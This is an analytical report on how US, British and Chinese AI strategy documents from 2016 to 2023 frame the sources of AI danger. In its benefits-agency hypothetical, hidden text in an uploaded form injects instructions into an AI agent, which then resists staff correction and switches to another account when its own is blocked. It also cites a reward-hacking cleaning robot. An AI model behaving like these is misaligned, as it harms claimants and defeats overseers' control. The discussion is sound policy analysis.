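# How national AI strategy documents located the source of AI danger

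## Three ways a government can locate the danger of AI

A national AI strategy is a document in which a government sets out what it wants from artificial intelligence and what it plans to do about it. Such documents multiplied in the late 2010s, and governments had adopted nearly 20 by February 2019, according to *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019). They deal mostly with research money, skills and industry, but they usually also describe what could go wrong. The United States, the United Kingdom, China, France and the institutions of the European Union have all published such descriptions since 2016, in strategies, laws and reports commissioned from outside experts. These accounts disagree about where the danger comes from, but broadly, a government can locate it in one of three places.

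A government can locate the danger in **human intent**, also called misuse, where people or states use AI to do harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the examples of fake videos used for political disruption and drones used as mobile bombs.

A government can locate the danger in **institutional failure**, where organisations and governments build, buy, use or oversee AI badly without anyone intending harm. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) retells the well-known case of an American model that picked out high-risk patients for care. The model used past healthcare costs as a stand-in for how ill people were. Black patients spend far less than others on care for the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers missed the problem even though they were explicitly worried about bias.

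A government can also locate the danger in **autonomous systems** that act against their makers' intentions or that nobody can correct or stop. This danger is also called loss of control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reserves that term for systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". A chatbot that invents a legal citation has malfunctioned, but it doesn't meet this definition because its user can end the chat.

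These labels are not standard. Bengio and colleagues sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and count loss of control as a malfunction, along with ordinary unreliability. The British government drew up its own three categories in 2023.

### Where one shades into the next

In a race between AI developers, each firm might cut back on testing for fear that a rival will release first, until one of them releases a system that nobody can correct. This loss of control would originate in institutions that had strong reasons to hurry and nobody to slow them down. Bengio and colleagues' account of loss of control allows for this scenario. A system might undermine control because somebody directs it to, or because it is misaligned, meaning that it tends to behave in ways its developers or users do not want. Companies under competitive pressure may also skimp on the safeguards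 that would have limited the damage.

Some experimental evidence supports the race mechanism, but it is fairly weak. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player one step forward. Unsafe moved the player 1.5 steps and earned more immediately, but it raised that player's chance of a setback on winning or tying the race. The researchers capped this chance at 10%, 60% or 90% and expected more caution under the higher caps. Their preregistered comparison of 60% against 90% showed no difference, and players' measured attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had. They also seemed more likely to choose it when they were behind, but the effect of race position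 was significant in only one of the two full models (p = 0.048, against p = 0.113 in the other). These patterns come from exploratory analysis of a game, so they make the mechanism plausible but give little indication of how strongly it acts on real companies.

The categories overlap in other ways too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that organisational failures can widen access to a dangerous system. Misuse can also involve autonomous systems. Someone who deliberately corrupts a training process can produce a misaligned model, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes as misuse enabling misalignment.

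Human intent shades gradually into institutional failure. A comment under *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that Sam Clarke wrote with Jess Whittlestone, describes the range using a scale from law: intent, oblique intent (the harm is a known side effect), recklessness (a known chance of harm), negligence (the person should have known) and accident (nobody could have expected it). A company that releases a model knowing that fraudsters will probably use it falls somewhere in the middle. A workable rule is to speak of human intent only where somebody wants the harm, or wants something that plainly requires it, and to treat the other cases as institutional failure whenever an organisation could have acted otherwise.

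### Two schemes from research

In 2019, analysts usually divided AI risks into misuse, where people use AI unethically, and accidents, where systems behave in unintended ways. Zwetsloot and Dafoe, who both worked with the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford, argued in an article that year that these categories cover only the last step in a causal chain. A policymaker who thinks about misuse asks how to deter or shut out a malicious person, and one who thinks about accidents asks how to get more careful engineers. Both assume that changing one agent's behaviour would make the harm much less likely.

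Often it would not, and for those cases they proposed a third perspective, structure, which covers the environment and incentives that push even competent and well-meaning people towards risky choices. They suggest it may be more useful to ask why an avalanche's slope became so steep than what set the avalanche off.

Their best example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned off the emergency brake. Better vision software would not have fixed the causes of that decision. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

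Later work, such as *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), accepts that the accident–misuse split neglects structural risks. But the 2019 scheme does not map neatly onto the three locations. "Accident" covers both a car that misreads a junction and a system that resists correction, and a government would respond to these very differently. "Structure" is also wider than institutional failure. In one of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples, AI makes it easier to track another state's nuclear submarines, which puts pressure on even defensively minded governments to escalate first in a crisis, even if no institution has failed. Clarke and Whittlestone warn that structure is a way of looking at any risk, so it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. The same applies to the three locations, which can classify the causes governments put forward but not the risks themselves.

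The other scheme is a coding system. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, a project based at MIT and the University of Queensland, collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks. Their causal taxonomy, which they adapted from a 2016 scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, gives each risk a value on three variables:

- **Entity:** a decision or action by a human causes the risk, or one by an AI system does.
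- **Intent:** the risk is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal (intentional) or an unexpected one (unintentional).
- **Timing:** the risk occurs before deployment or after it.

Each variable also has an "other" value, for risks that fit neither option or that the original authors left vague.

Combining the categories for entity and intent produces roughly the three locations. Intentional human risks are roughly misuse, and unintentional human risks are roughly institutional failure. Intentional AI risks are the core of loss of control, while unintentional AI risks are ordinary malfunctions. But "intentional" in this scheme doesn't require malice, so a firm that expects harm and goes ahead is grouped with a fraudster. "Human" also covers both a lone criminal and a ministry. Institutions appear only in the project's separate taxonomy of domains, which lists "competitive dynamics" and "governance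 failure" under socioeconomic and environmental harm.

The team could code 1,480 of the risks this way. The frameworks attributed 42% of risks to AI systems and 38% to humans, and they presented 35% as intentional and 35% as unintentional. These percentages don't measure how often each kind of harm happens, because coders recorded every risk as the framework presented it. A single reviewer coded each risk, and nobody outside the team has yet tested whether independent coders would agree.

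### One incident, three descriptions

Suppose that a national benefits agency uses an AI agent (a system that takes actions through software with little supervision) to check claimants' files and stop payments that look wrong. Over one weekend the agent stops 9,000 payments, nearly all of which the claimants were owed. Real agents have this sort of power. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) traces a set of real incidents to agents' tools for irreversible actions, which let them send emails, execute code and modify databases.

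Investigators establish that a man with a grudge had uploaded a form with hidden text that told the agent to treat a whole district's claims as fraudulent. The agency had a savings target to meet, so it had dropped the rule that a caseworker must approve each decision to stop payments. Its appeals line closed on Friday evening. The developer had trained the agent to maximise the overpayments it prevented. When night staff restored the payments, the agent stopped them again, and when they blocked its account, it used another to keep stopping payments.

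A minister who locates the danger in human intent will say that an attacker used a public service to harm the public. The minister would respond with policing and limits on access, which means finding the attacker, verifying who uploads documents and hardening the system against hidden instructions. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) pairs intentional risks with measures of this type, including identity checks on customers, disruption of malicious uses and stronger security.

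An auditor who sees institutional failure will say the agency removed a safeguard to save money and left claimants with nobody to call. The remedy is then an independent audit before the agency delegates such decisions, liability for the losses, and a right of appeal that takes effect before payments stop. For unintentional risks, the same 2025 paper lists accountability mechanisms and analysis of what caused the failure.

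An AI safety researcher will look at the second account, in which the agent's target only approximated what the agency wanted (Bengio and colleagues call this goal misspecification) and the agent kept pursuing it after the people in charge had tried to stop it. This account leads to tests for such behaviour before release, containment (fewer permissions, no spare accounts) and a working shutdown procedure.

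All of these descriptions are true. If the police catch the man and nothing else changes, the agent still has a bad target and the power to act on it. Restoring the caseworker's approval would have limited the harm from both the attack and the bad target, which is a decent argument that the institutional remedy would do the most to reduce the danger in this case. But it only helps if the agent can't bypass the approval step, and what happened with the second account is a reason to doubt that. The MIT scheme would code the incident as human and intentional, human and unintentional, or AI and intentional, depending on who wrote it up. This makes the scheme useful for studying government documents, because it records how an author explains an incident.

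### How to read a document for its frame

Such an account is called a frame. *Framing* (Entman 2015), the Danish translation of a 1993 article that remains a standard reference, defines framing as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more prominent in a text. A frame typically defines a problem, diagnoses its cause, makes a moral judgement and recommends a treatment. In Entman's example, American news stories that used the Cold War frame treated civil wars abroad as problems, blamed communist rebels, condemned atheist aggression and recommended American support for the other side.

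The grammatical subject of a sentence about harm often shows where a strategy document locates the danger. "Terrorists could use AI to design a pathogen" locates it in human intent, "departments may rely on systems they have not checked" in institutions, and "advanced systems may evade oversight" in the machine. Many official sentences name no one ("harms may arise"), which gives a government nobody to regulate. These sentences resemble what the political scientist Deborah Stone calls an accidental causal story. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Developing Causal Stories* explains that in this kind of story a problem comes from fate or luck, like a flood, and is nobody's fault.

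Grammar is cheap, however, and the treatment is better evidence. A study of Canada's AI strategy, *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), has a sensible rule: a passage counts as policy only if it specifies an action that the government has taken, has committed to or plans to pursue. General statements about AI's benefits do not count, and general statements of alarm should fare no better. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) offers a finer scale, which runs from no consideration of a risk, through a bare mention and some guidelines, up to clear requirements and a comprehensive framework. A strategy might spend ten pages on loss of control and then fund only a fraud squad. Its rhetoric and its policy would then have different frames, and a reader should report both. (Sums of money need some care, because remedies differ in price. A small testing team may cost far less than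 an appeals system and still reflect a more serious worry.)

Simply counting mentions of a risk can be very misleading. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) announces a project in which researchers used language models to map more than 1,000 governance documents onto risk taxonomies. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Governance Map* cautions that the models tend to credit a document with covering a risk when it merely contains governance language.

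Entman thinks that a text's omissions can guide its audience as much as what it includes. According to *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025), Bareis and Katzenbach studied policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany and found that all four countries present AI as inevitable. A government that starts from this assumption has already left out one possible remedy, which is not to build or use a system. Entman warns, however, that finding a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influences readers.

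### How far a document commits a government

The same sentence about danger carries different weight in a law and in a discussion paper.

| Type | Who speaks | What it commits the government to |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion paper | A ministry or agency, thinking aloud | Very little; it invites comments and may float ideas that ministers later drop |
| Commissioned report | Outside experts, at a government's request | Nothing until the government adopts a recommendation; it may also ignore or disown the report |
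| Parliamentary report | A committee of legislators, often including the opposition | At most a reply; in Britain the government normally answers within two months and may reject everything |
| Strategy | The government itself | A political promise, firm where it names a budget, a body and a date |
| Law | The legislature, or the executive under powers it holds | Legal duties, though enforcement still needs staff and money |

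A document's title is a poor guide to what type of document it is. A British white paper usually sets out policy that ministers intend to carry out, while a white paper from the European Commission usually opens a consultation. Some documents don't fit neatly into one type. An American executive order binds federal agencies, but the next president can revoke it, and a plan from China's State Council directs ministries and provinces but is not a statute. The *International AI Safety Report* is only loosely tied to the governments that support it. Governments asked for it at a summit in 2023, more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, and the British government's AI Security Institute supplies staff for its secretariat. Yet its disclaimer states that it does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it, and it makes no specific policy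 recommendations.

Who writes a document probably also affects where it locates the danger. A ministry that blames institutional failure is partly blaming itself and its suppliers, which it doesn't do when it blames criminals, foreign states or runaway machines. Outside experts and opposition legislators have less to lose by blaming the agency. One would therefore expect institutional failure to feature more in commissioned and parliamentary reports than in strategies, and to receive less emphasis when a government turns those reports into a strategy.

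## American and British reports before ChatGPT, 2016–2022

In the six years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, American and British officials mostly described AI danger as something that hostile people or careless organisations would cause. They also knew the argument that a very capable system might escape human control, and some wrote about it openly, but it led to very little policy before 2023.

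### The White House reports of October 2016

The Obama administration published two documents together in October 2016. The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) surveys the technology and makes recommendations to agencies, universities and industry. Officials wrote it after five public workshops and a call for comments that brought in 161 responses. Its companion, NITRD's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, sets priorities for the research that the government pays for. (NITRD is the federal programme that coordinates computing research.)

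The council fairly described the fear of superintelligence, which is that a sufficiently intelligent system could design a better one, which could design a better one still, until machines were far more intelligent than people and humanity had lost control of its future or died out. The council nevertheless judged that this prospect "should have little impact on current policy".

The council's reasoning was partly about timing. It agreed with what it took to be the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI (a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks) was at least decades away. The covering letter called it very unlikely within 20 years. The evidence in the report doesn't really support that much confidence. In one survey it includes, half of the AI researchers gave at least even odds of human-level AI by 2040. A review of past technology forecasts,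 also in the report, found that those looking more than ten years ahead were rarely more accurate than a coin flip.

The council also argued that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not fears about superintelligence are justified. It wanted the government to deal with the security, privacy and safety problems already visible, and to fund research on the longer-term ones.

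This was a reasonable position in 2016, when the most impressive systems played Go or labelled photographs. But it does not hold when the two beliefs call for different measures. A government that takes loss of control seriously might restrict who can train the most capable systems, or make developers show before release that they can shut a system down. Such rules would impose a heavy burden and achieve little if the fear is baseless. The council did not consider such measures when it made the argument.

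The council recommended that a federal subcommittee track milestones in AI and report to senior officials, and that industry tell the government when a milestone was near. The milestone researchers suggested most often was transfer learning, where a system applies what it learned on one task to others. The council's example was a model that learns to translate English into Spanish and can then more quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian. Large language models could do all of these by the end of 2022. Monitoring fits the argument that policy can stay the same for now, since it helps officials notice when policy needs to change. But the council asked companies for this information without proposing to require it, and it foresaw that competition might make commercial laboratories more secretive.

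#### Fairness and safety engineering

The council gave much more space to harm from organisations that use AI without understanding it. Some American judges were using commercial risk scores in sentencing and bail hearings, and the news organisation ProPublica had published evidence that one such tool was racially biased. The council said that an algorithm can be biased even when its developers are not, contrary to a common belief.

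It borrowed an example from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt. Suppose a website trains a model to detect false names. Invented names are often unique, so the model learns to flag any first name that appears only once in the data. People from a small ethnic group with its own naming traditions also tend to have names that appear only once, so the site wrongly flags more of them. These errors happen because the group is small, even though nobody has singled it out and the data may represent the whole population accurately.

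Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, told one of the workshops that the best available protection was extensive testing, which meant listing the bad outcomes and building a specialised test for each. The council recommended that federal agencies take "extra care" over the efficacy and fairness of systems that help make consequential decisions about individuals. It also wanted agencies to review the terms of grants that state and local governments might spend on such systems. The White House was thus treating the danger as institutional failure, some of it in its own agencies and grant programmes. The grant recommendation had more potential force because grant conditions, unlike an appeal for care, can bind a police department.

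The council's main safety concern was moving AI from the laboratory into an open world full of situations that no designer had anticipated. It quoted at length from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues that uses a hypothetical cleaning robot as an example. If its designers reward the robot for seeing no mess, it might switch off its own vision or cover the mess up. If they want it to learn by exploring, it might try putting a wet mop into an electrical socket. Many accounts of loss of control rest on the same basic mechanism, a system doing something other than what its makers intended, but with humanity's future at stake.

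The council treated it as a problem of engineering maturity. Engineering fields usually begin as a craft, pass through a commercial stage guided by rules of thumb, and eventually develop rigorous methods and trained professionals. AI was still partly a craft. The council asked AI and safety professionals to develop it into a mature field of safety engineering by learning from people who build aircraft and power plants. It did not propose a regulator for this work.

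The research plan goes further into the technical causes. NITRD lists goal misspecification and behaviour that emerges after deployment among the reasons why AI systems are hard to make safe. One paragraph deals with systems that might eventually rewrite their own software. It calls for research on:

- architectures that check whether a system still behaves consistently with its designers' original goals;
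- ways of confining a system while people evaluate it;
- methods for a system to infer what its users value;
- value frameworks that provably survive self-modification.

So the administration that told policymakers not to let superintelligence drive their decisions also asked scientists to work on containing it. The two positions are consistent because the council had made long-term research part of its answer. But a research priority is a weak commitment. The Trump administration's 2019 update of the plan, *The National Artificial Intelligence R&D Strategic Plan*, explains that it sets expectations for the overall portfolio and does not define specific research agendas for agencies.

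In December 2016 the Executive Office of the President published the follow-up report on automation and jobs that the October report had promised. Barack Obama left office the next month, so his administration had little time to do more. The research plan lasted longest of these documents. Its 2019 update added a strategy on partnerships with industry, universities and allies, and the Biden administration issued another update, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023).

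### Britain: industry first, then a sentence about AGI

British policy initially focused on growing the AI industry. In 2017 the government asked the computer scientist Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti, then chief executive of the drug-discovery company BenevolentAI, to review the sector. Their report, *Growing the Artificial Intelligence Industry in the UK*, made 18 recommendations, mostly about data, skills and research. The report came closest to discussing danger when it raised the concern that people would not understand or trust decisions made with AI. It proposed that the data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science, develop guidance on how organisations should explain such decisions. The two bodies published the guidance in 2020.

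Ministers quickly adopted much of the rest. In April 2018 they announced a deal with the industry worth nearly £1 billion, and they later set up an advisory AI Council and funded 16 centres for doctoral training. That is an unusually good result for a commissioned report, but Hall and Pesenti had recommended growth to ministers who already wanted it, so it is not much evidence of how the same ministers would have received a report on danger.

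In April 2018, a House of Lords committee published *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*. The committee thought the real risks of AI were more mundane than superintelligent machines, and worried about prejudice in historical data and large companies' hold over data. It also suggested principles for a code of conduct, including that nobody should give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people. The committee judged, and the government agreed, that it was too early for general rules covering all AI, and that the regulators already responsible for each sector could best judge what their sector needed.

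By September 2021 ministers were less sure about leaving AI to existing regulators, though the UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) still sets out the case for doing so. It argues that many AI harms are extensions of older problems, such as discrimination, and that the detail has to be worked out for each use whatever the general law. It adds that regulators had already begun to respond and could move faster than Parliament could create a new regime, and that AI's effects are difficult to separate from those of other technologies.

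Officials also noted that under this approach regulators might contradict one another or leave gaps between their responsibilities, and that the debate might narrow to data protection. They promised a white paper for early 2022 that would consider removing rules, keeping the existing arrangement or adding cross-sector principles.

The case for sector regulators is fairly good if harm arises where an organisation uses a system, since a medical regulator can judge a diagnostic tool and a financial regulator can judge a lending model. The case is much weaker for a general system that operates in every sector and resists correction, because no single regulator would be responsible for it.

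The same strategy acknowledges that such a system might exist one day. Officials wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might sound like science fiction, but that concern about "non-human-aligned systems" was not confined to the fringes of the field. They linked to a 2016 article by Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell titled "Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence". Ministers would concentrate first on the economic and social effects of existing systems, but they also committed to taking the possibility of AGI seriously and steering the technology in a "human-aligned direction". Both governments put present harms first, but the British one clearly departed from the American position of 2016 by treating preparation for AGI as part of its job.

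#### The strategy's page on risk

Near its end, the strategy states that the government takes the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. It then lists dangers "here and now": deepfakes, targeted misinformation from authoritarian regimes, and attacks on consumers or critical infrastructure. The government's stated aim is to protect the country from both "bad actors using AI" and risks inherent in "unsafe future versions of the technology itself", which places human intent and autonomous systems side by side as sources of danger. The same chapter covers institutional failure separately, in passages on bias, accountability and the government's own use of algorithms.

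The remedies are much less even. Against concerning actors, ministers had the National Security and Investment Act, which lets them block or attach conditions to takeovers. For institutional failure they planned a standard for algorithmic transparency in government and a roadmap for AI assurance, meaning independent checks on whether systems are trustworthy. Against unsafe future systems, they offered two actions at the very end of the chapter's list:

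- **Action 9** was to coordinate work across government to assess long-term AI safety and risks accurately. This would include evaluating the government's technical expertise and the value of research infrastructure.
- **Action 10** was to work with national security, defence and leading researchers on how to "anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks".

Both actions are about finding things out, a defensible place to start, since officials could hardly regulate a risk they had no means of assessing. But neither came with funding or would oblige a company to do anything.

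The timetable at the front of the strategy gives officials six months to set up "medium and long term horizon scanning functions" to make the government more aware of AI safety. It schedules the work on catastrophic risk for the "next 12 months and beyond", with no firm deadline, and describes it as understanding which public sector actions could "safely advance AI and mitigate catastrophic risks". This wording makes the action appear to be partly about promoting AI, whereas the full chapter presents it as prevention.

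There is little public evidence of what officials did about either action before 2023. They may have done some of the work internally, particularly on action 10, which involved the security services, but neither action seems to have produced a dedicated body, budget or published risk assessment in that period. Other items on the same list moved faster, such as the Ministry of Defence's approach to using AI, which was published in June 2022.

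Meanwhile, the regulatory work moved away from long-term risk. In a July 2022 policy paper, the government asked regulators to focus on high-risk concerns rather than "hypothetical or low risks". The white paper due in early 2022 did not appear until March 2023. The government may have lacked conviction, but political disruption could also explain this record. Britain had three prime ministers in 2022, and by that September both ministers who had signed the strategy's foreword had left the departments responsible for it. The Office for AI, which was supposed to coordinate action 9, was also small, and the government's AI staff did not grow substantially until 2023.

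### The National Security Commission on AI

American legislators, meanwhile, had asked how AI would affect the country's power. According to The Washington Times (2021), a 2018 defence bill created the National Security Commission on AI, and Congress and the secretaries of defence and commerce selected its members. The former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired it. Its 15 members included senior figures from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, along with Andrew Moore, who had by then worked at Google.

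NSCAI's *Final Report*, published in March 2021, located the main danger in rival states. It said China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States in AI within a decade. Russia, China and others were already using cyberattacks and disinformation against Americans, and AI was making both worse. Cheap tools such as deepfakes and lethal drones would also reach terrorists and criminals. The trade publication Inside Defense observed that the commission framed most of its findings around competition with China.

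The commission wanted to limit rivals' access to AI, for instance through tighter export controls. But it expected them to have AI anyway, so it thought the greatest danger was that the United States would have too little. It argued that people could not keep up with machine-speed attacks without AI, so the armed forces and intelligence agencies had to adopt it quickly. Officials who agree that the danger comes from hostile people can therefore still disagree about whether to slow AI down or speed it up, depending on whether they think they can keep it from those people.

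The commission recommended large public investments in cloud computing and AI research, and several commissioners worked for companies that could expect to benefit. That is a reason not to treat the report as disinterested advice, though it doesn't make the recommendations wrong. As outsiders, the commissioners were free to criticise the government, but they criticised it mainly for being slow to buy and build AI.

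#### Unreliable weapons

The commissioners did see danger in military systems that fail. NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* warned that unchecked use of autonomous weapons around the world could unintentionally escalate a conflict. According to the law and security journal Just Security, the commission attributed this risk to system failures, unknown interactions between systems in combat, problems between people and machines, and a pace of warfare that leaves less time to calm a crisis. This danger is mostly one of institutional failure, since armed forces would be deploying systems they had not tested well enough.

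The commission was much more worried about this failure in other countries. It judged that existing Pentagon procedures could ensure safe and lawful weapons, but saw "little evidence" that competitors' procedures were as rigorous. It therefore opposed a global ban. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* contrasts this position with campaigners' view that fully autonomous weapons cannot be trusted to obey the laws of war.

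The commission instead proposed that the United States publicly affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and press Russia and China to do the same. Nobody could verify such promises, but the commission argued that they would still help. It called the situation a classic prisoner's dilemma, in which each country has less reason to automate its nuclear command if it is confident that the others have not.

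That reasoning describes what game theorists call an assurance game, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, each country prefers restraint as long as its rivals show restraint, so a promise can help by building confidence. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by breaking the agreement whatever the other side does, so a promise that nobody can check is worth very little. The recommendation therefore makes sense only if Russia and China also regard automated launch as dangerous. The commission admitted that this was unclear, and that some leaders might trust a machine more than people to carry out a launch order.

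Except when discussing weapons, the commission treated unreliability mainly as an obstacle to adoption. It wrote that if systems do not work as designed, leaders will not adopt them, operators will not use them and Congress will not fund them. Its remedies included research on robust systems, better testing at the Pentagon and a senior official responsible for AI in each agency.

In a submission with two other research groups, the Future of Life Institute (2020), a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, urged the commission to think well beyond traditional strategic concerns. The executive summary of the commission's final report does not mention general AI or superintelligence.

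#### What became law or budget

The commission made adoption easy by supplying draft legislation and executive orders, as NSCAI explained in its preface. The results for its main recommendations were mixed:

| Recommendation | What followed |
|---|---|
| Rebuild advanced chip manufacturing at home | Congress provided about $52 billion for semiconductors in the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 |
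| Control exports of chipmaking equipment together with allies | The Commerce Department restricted exports to China in October 2022; Japan and the Netherlands agreed to their own controls in 2023 |
| Affirm that only humans can authorise nuclear use, and seek the same from rivals | The Pentagon committed to keeping a human "in the loop" in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review; the American and Chinese presidents affirmed human control in November 2024 |
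| Create a National Technology Foundation | Congress did not create one, but wrote a new technology directorate at the National Science Foundation into the 2022 act |
| Build a national AI research infrastructure | A task force that Congress had already ordered drew up a plan; a pilot began in January 2024 |
| Double civilian AI research funding each year, to $32 billion by 2026 | Congress did not follow this path; a group of senators was still calling for $32 billion a year in May 2024 |
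| Create a Technology Competitiveness Council under the vice president, and a digital service academy | Neither came into being |

The money and the firmest rules went to competition with China. This fits the commission's frame but doesn't show that the commission caused it. Congress had authorised the chip incentives in January 2021, two months before the final report. A worldwide chip shortage and lobbying by manufacturers then gave Congress other reasons to fund them. The nuclear statement is better evidence of influence, because the commission had asked for it in that particular document. However, the statement restated existing policy and required no spending.

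### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

In October 2022 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which had also led the work on the 2016 reports, published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. The *Blueprint* located the danger in automated decisions by hospitals, employers, lenders, landlords, schools and public agencies. One example was a model for predicting sepsis that hundreds of American hospitals had adopted. An independent study found that it performed worse than its designer had claimed and wore staff out with false alarms. Another was a hiring tool that learned from a mostly male workforce and rejected women. A few examples involved deliberate misuse, such as stalkers following victims with trackers made for finding lost belongings, but most involved organisations using faulty systems for legitimate purposes.

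The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights sets out five principles. People should have safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, and control over their data. They should know when an automated system is in use and why it reached its result. Where appropriate, they should be able to opt out and reach a person who can fix problems.

These principles make whoever builds or deploys the system responsible for it. A hospital, for instance, should test a model before relying on it, keep checking it afterwards and give patients a way to complain. The national security commission had also asked for redress and due process, but mainly because public agencies would need public trust to use AI. The *Blueprint*'s purpose is to protect the individual. It sometimes calls for an agency to delay a system or not deploy it, whereas the commission wanted the government to adopt AI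 faster.

The two documents could both be right, since they dealt largely with different parts of government. The *Blueprint* said its principles might not fully apply to some law enforcement and national security work, which was the commission's main subject. But the documents had very different consequences. By the end of 2022, chips and export controls had money and legal force behind them. The *Blueprint* opened with a notice that it was non-binding and was not government policy, so a patient or job applicant could enforce its five principles only where another law already protected them.

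## China's 2017 plan and the rules that followed, 2017–2023

China's State Council, roughly a cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017, nine months after the White House reports. The council wanted China to become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. In the Future of Humanity Institute's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018), Jeffrey Ding notes that the plan was also the Chinese government's first outline of AI safety measures.

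### The dangers the State Council listed

The plan describes the dangers of AI mainly in one paragraph near the start, after paragraphs on international competition, economic growth and public services. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the State Council warns that AI may change the structure of employment, disrupt law and social norms, violate personal privacy and challenge the norms of international relations. It expects far-reaching effects on government, economic security and social stability, and wants AI's development to be "safe, reliable, and controllable".

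In this paragraph, the trouble comes from workers, courts and ministries being unprepared for the technology, rather than from people who intend harm or machines that disobey. That is closest to institutional failure, although some of it fits better under what Zwetsloot and Dafoe call structure. For example, a factory that replaces its workers with robots may be doing exactly what its managers intended and still cause unemployment.

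The list omits the government's own use of AI. Just before the list, the State Council praises AI's ability to "grasp group cognition and psychological changes" and calls AI irreplaceable for maintaining social stability. It therefore treats AI as both a possible threat to stability and a means of protecting it. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) pointed out that facial recognition was already helping the authorities track down dissidents as well as criminals.

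The State Council also worried that China had too little AI. It admitted that the country lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and it treated AI as a matter of national security because countries were competing over it. Four years later, the American national security commission made much the same argument about competition with China.

### One word for safety and security

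The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, so an English translator has to choose between them. DigiChina's translators wrote "safe, reliable, and controllable", but later in the plan they rendered a similar phrase as "secure and controllable" and one heading as "Establish an AI security supervision and evaluation system". A commenter on *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong that links to the analysis by Creemers and colleagues, objects that the translators used "security" throughout that passage without considering the context. The commenter uses "AI safety supervision" in the heading instead.

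Translating *anquan* as "security" or "safety" can change where the danger seems to come from. "AI security" suggests deliberate harm by spies, hackers and hostile states, while "AI safety" suggests systems that fail or misbehave. Context sometimes shows which word fits. Research on AI's effects on state secrets is about security, while tests of a system's uncertainty and interpretability look more like safety. But the State Council also wants an *anquan* early warning mechanism, which could watch for either kind of danger, and a Chinese official using the word does not have to choose between them.

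Creemers and colleagues note that China's leaders see reliance on foreign technology as a security risk, so a "secure" system might simply be one that runs on Chinese chips. Counting how often "safety" or "security" appears in an English translation would therefore reveal little about what the drafters feared.

### The safeguards in section V

Most of the plan's safeguards are in section V, which covers supporting measures. They appear mainly in the parts on law and ethics and on *anquan* supervision. Other parts of the section cover tax incentives, patents and popular science.

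The State Council asks for research on civil and criminal liability and for a system of traceability and accountability. Traceability means keeping enough records to link a harmful result to whoever was responsible. The Chinese text, printed in the State Council's gazette (国务院, 2017), also calls for a code of ethics for the people who research and design AI products, which makes identifiable people answerable for what they build. DigiChina's English translation less clearly describes it as a code for the products.

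Supervision has two tiers, to which the State Council gives equal weight:

- **Design accountability** makes developers answer for how they build a system.
- **Application supervision** covers how organisations use it.

If a self-driving car hits a pedestrian at night, the fault is in the design if its developers trained it almost entirely on daytime images, and in the application if the operator ignored a warning not to run it after dark. The State Council wants supervision of the whole process, from the algorithm to the finished product and its use. In principle, that would reach further than sector regulators who mostly see AI once a hospital or bank is using it.

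The State Council also wants heavier penalties for data abuse, privacy violations and unethical conduct, but does not define the offences or set fines. It asks for systematic tests of complexity, risk, uncertainty and interpretability, along with a shared test platform and safety certification. By 2025 China was supposed to have an initial system of AI laws and the ability to assess and control AI's *anquan* risks.

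In the 2017 plan, the State Council told officials to focus on employment in the near term and social ethics in the long term, which was an unusual order of priorities. American and British officials tended to associate the long term with superintelligence or AGI. The Chinese emphasis on jobs was probably partly about stability, since mass unemployment would be a political problem as well as an economic one. The State Council proposed retraining and lifelong education as the remedy for unemployment in a separate part of section V.

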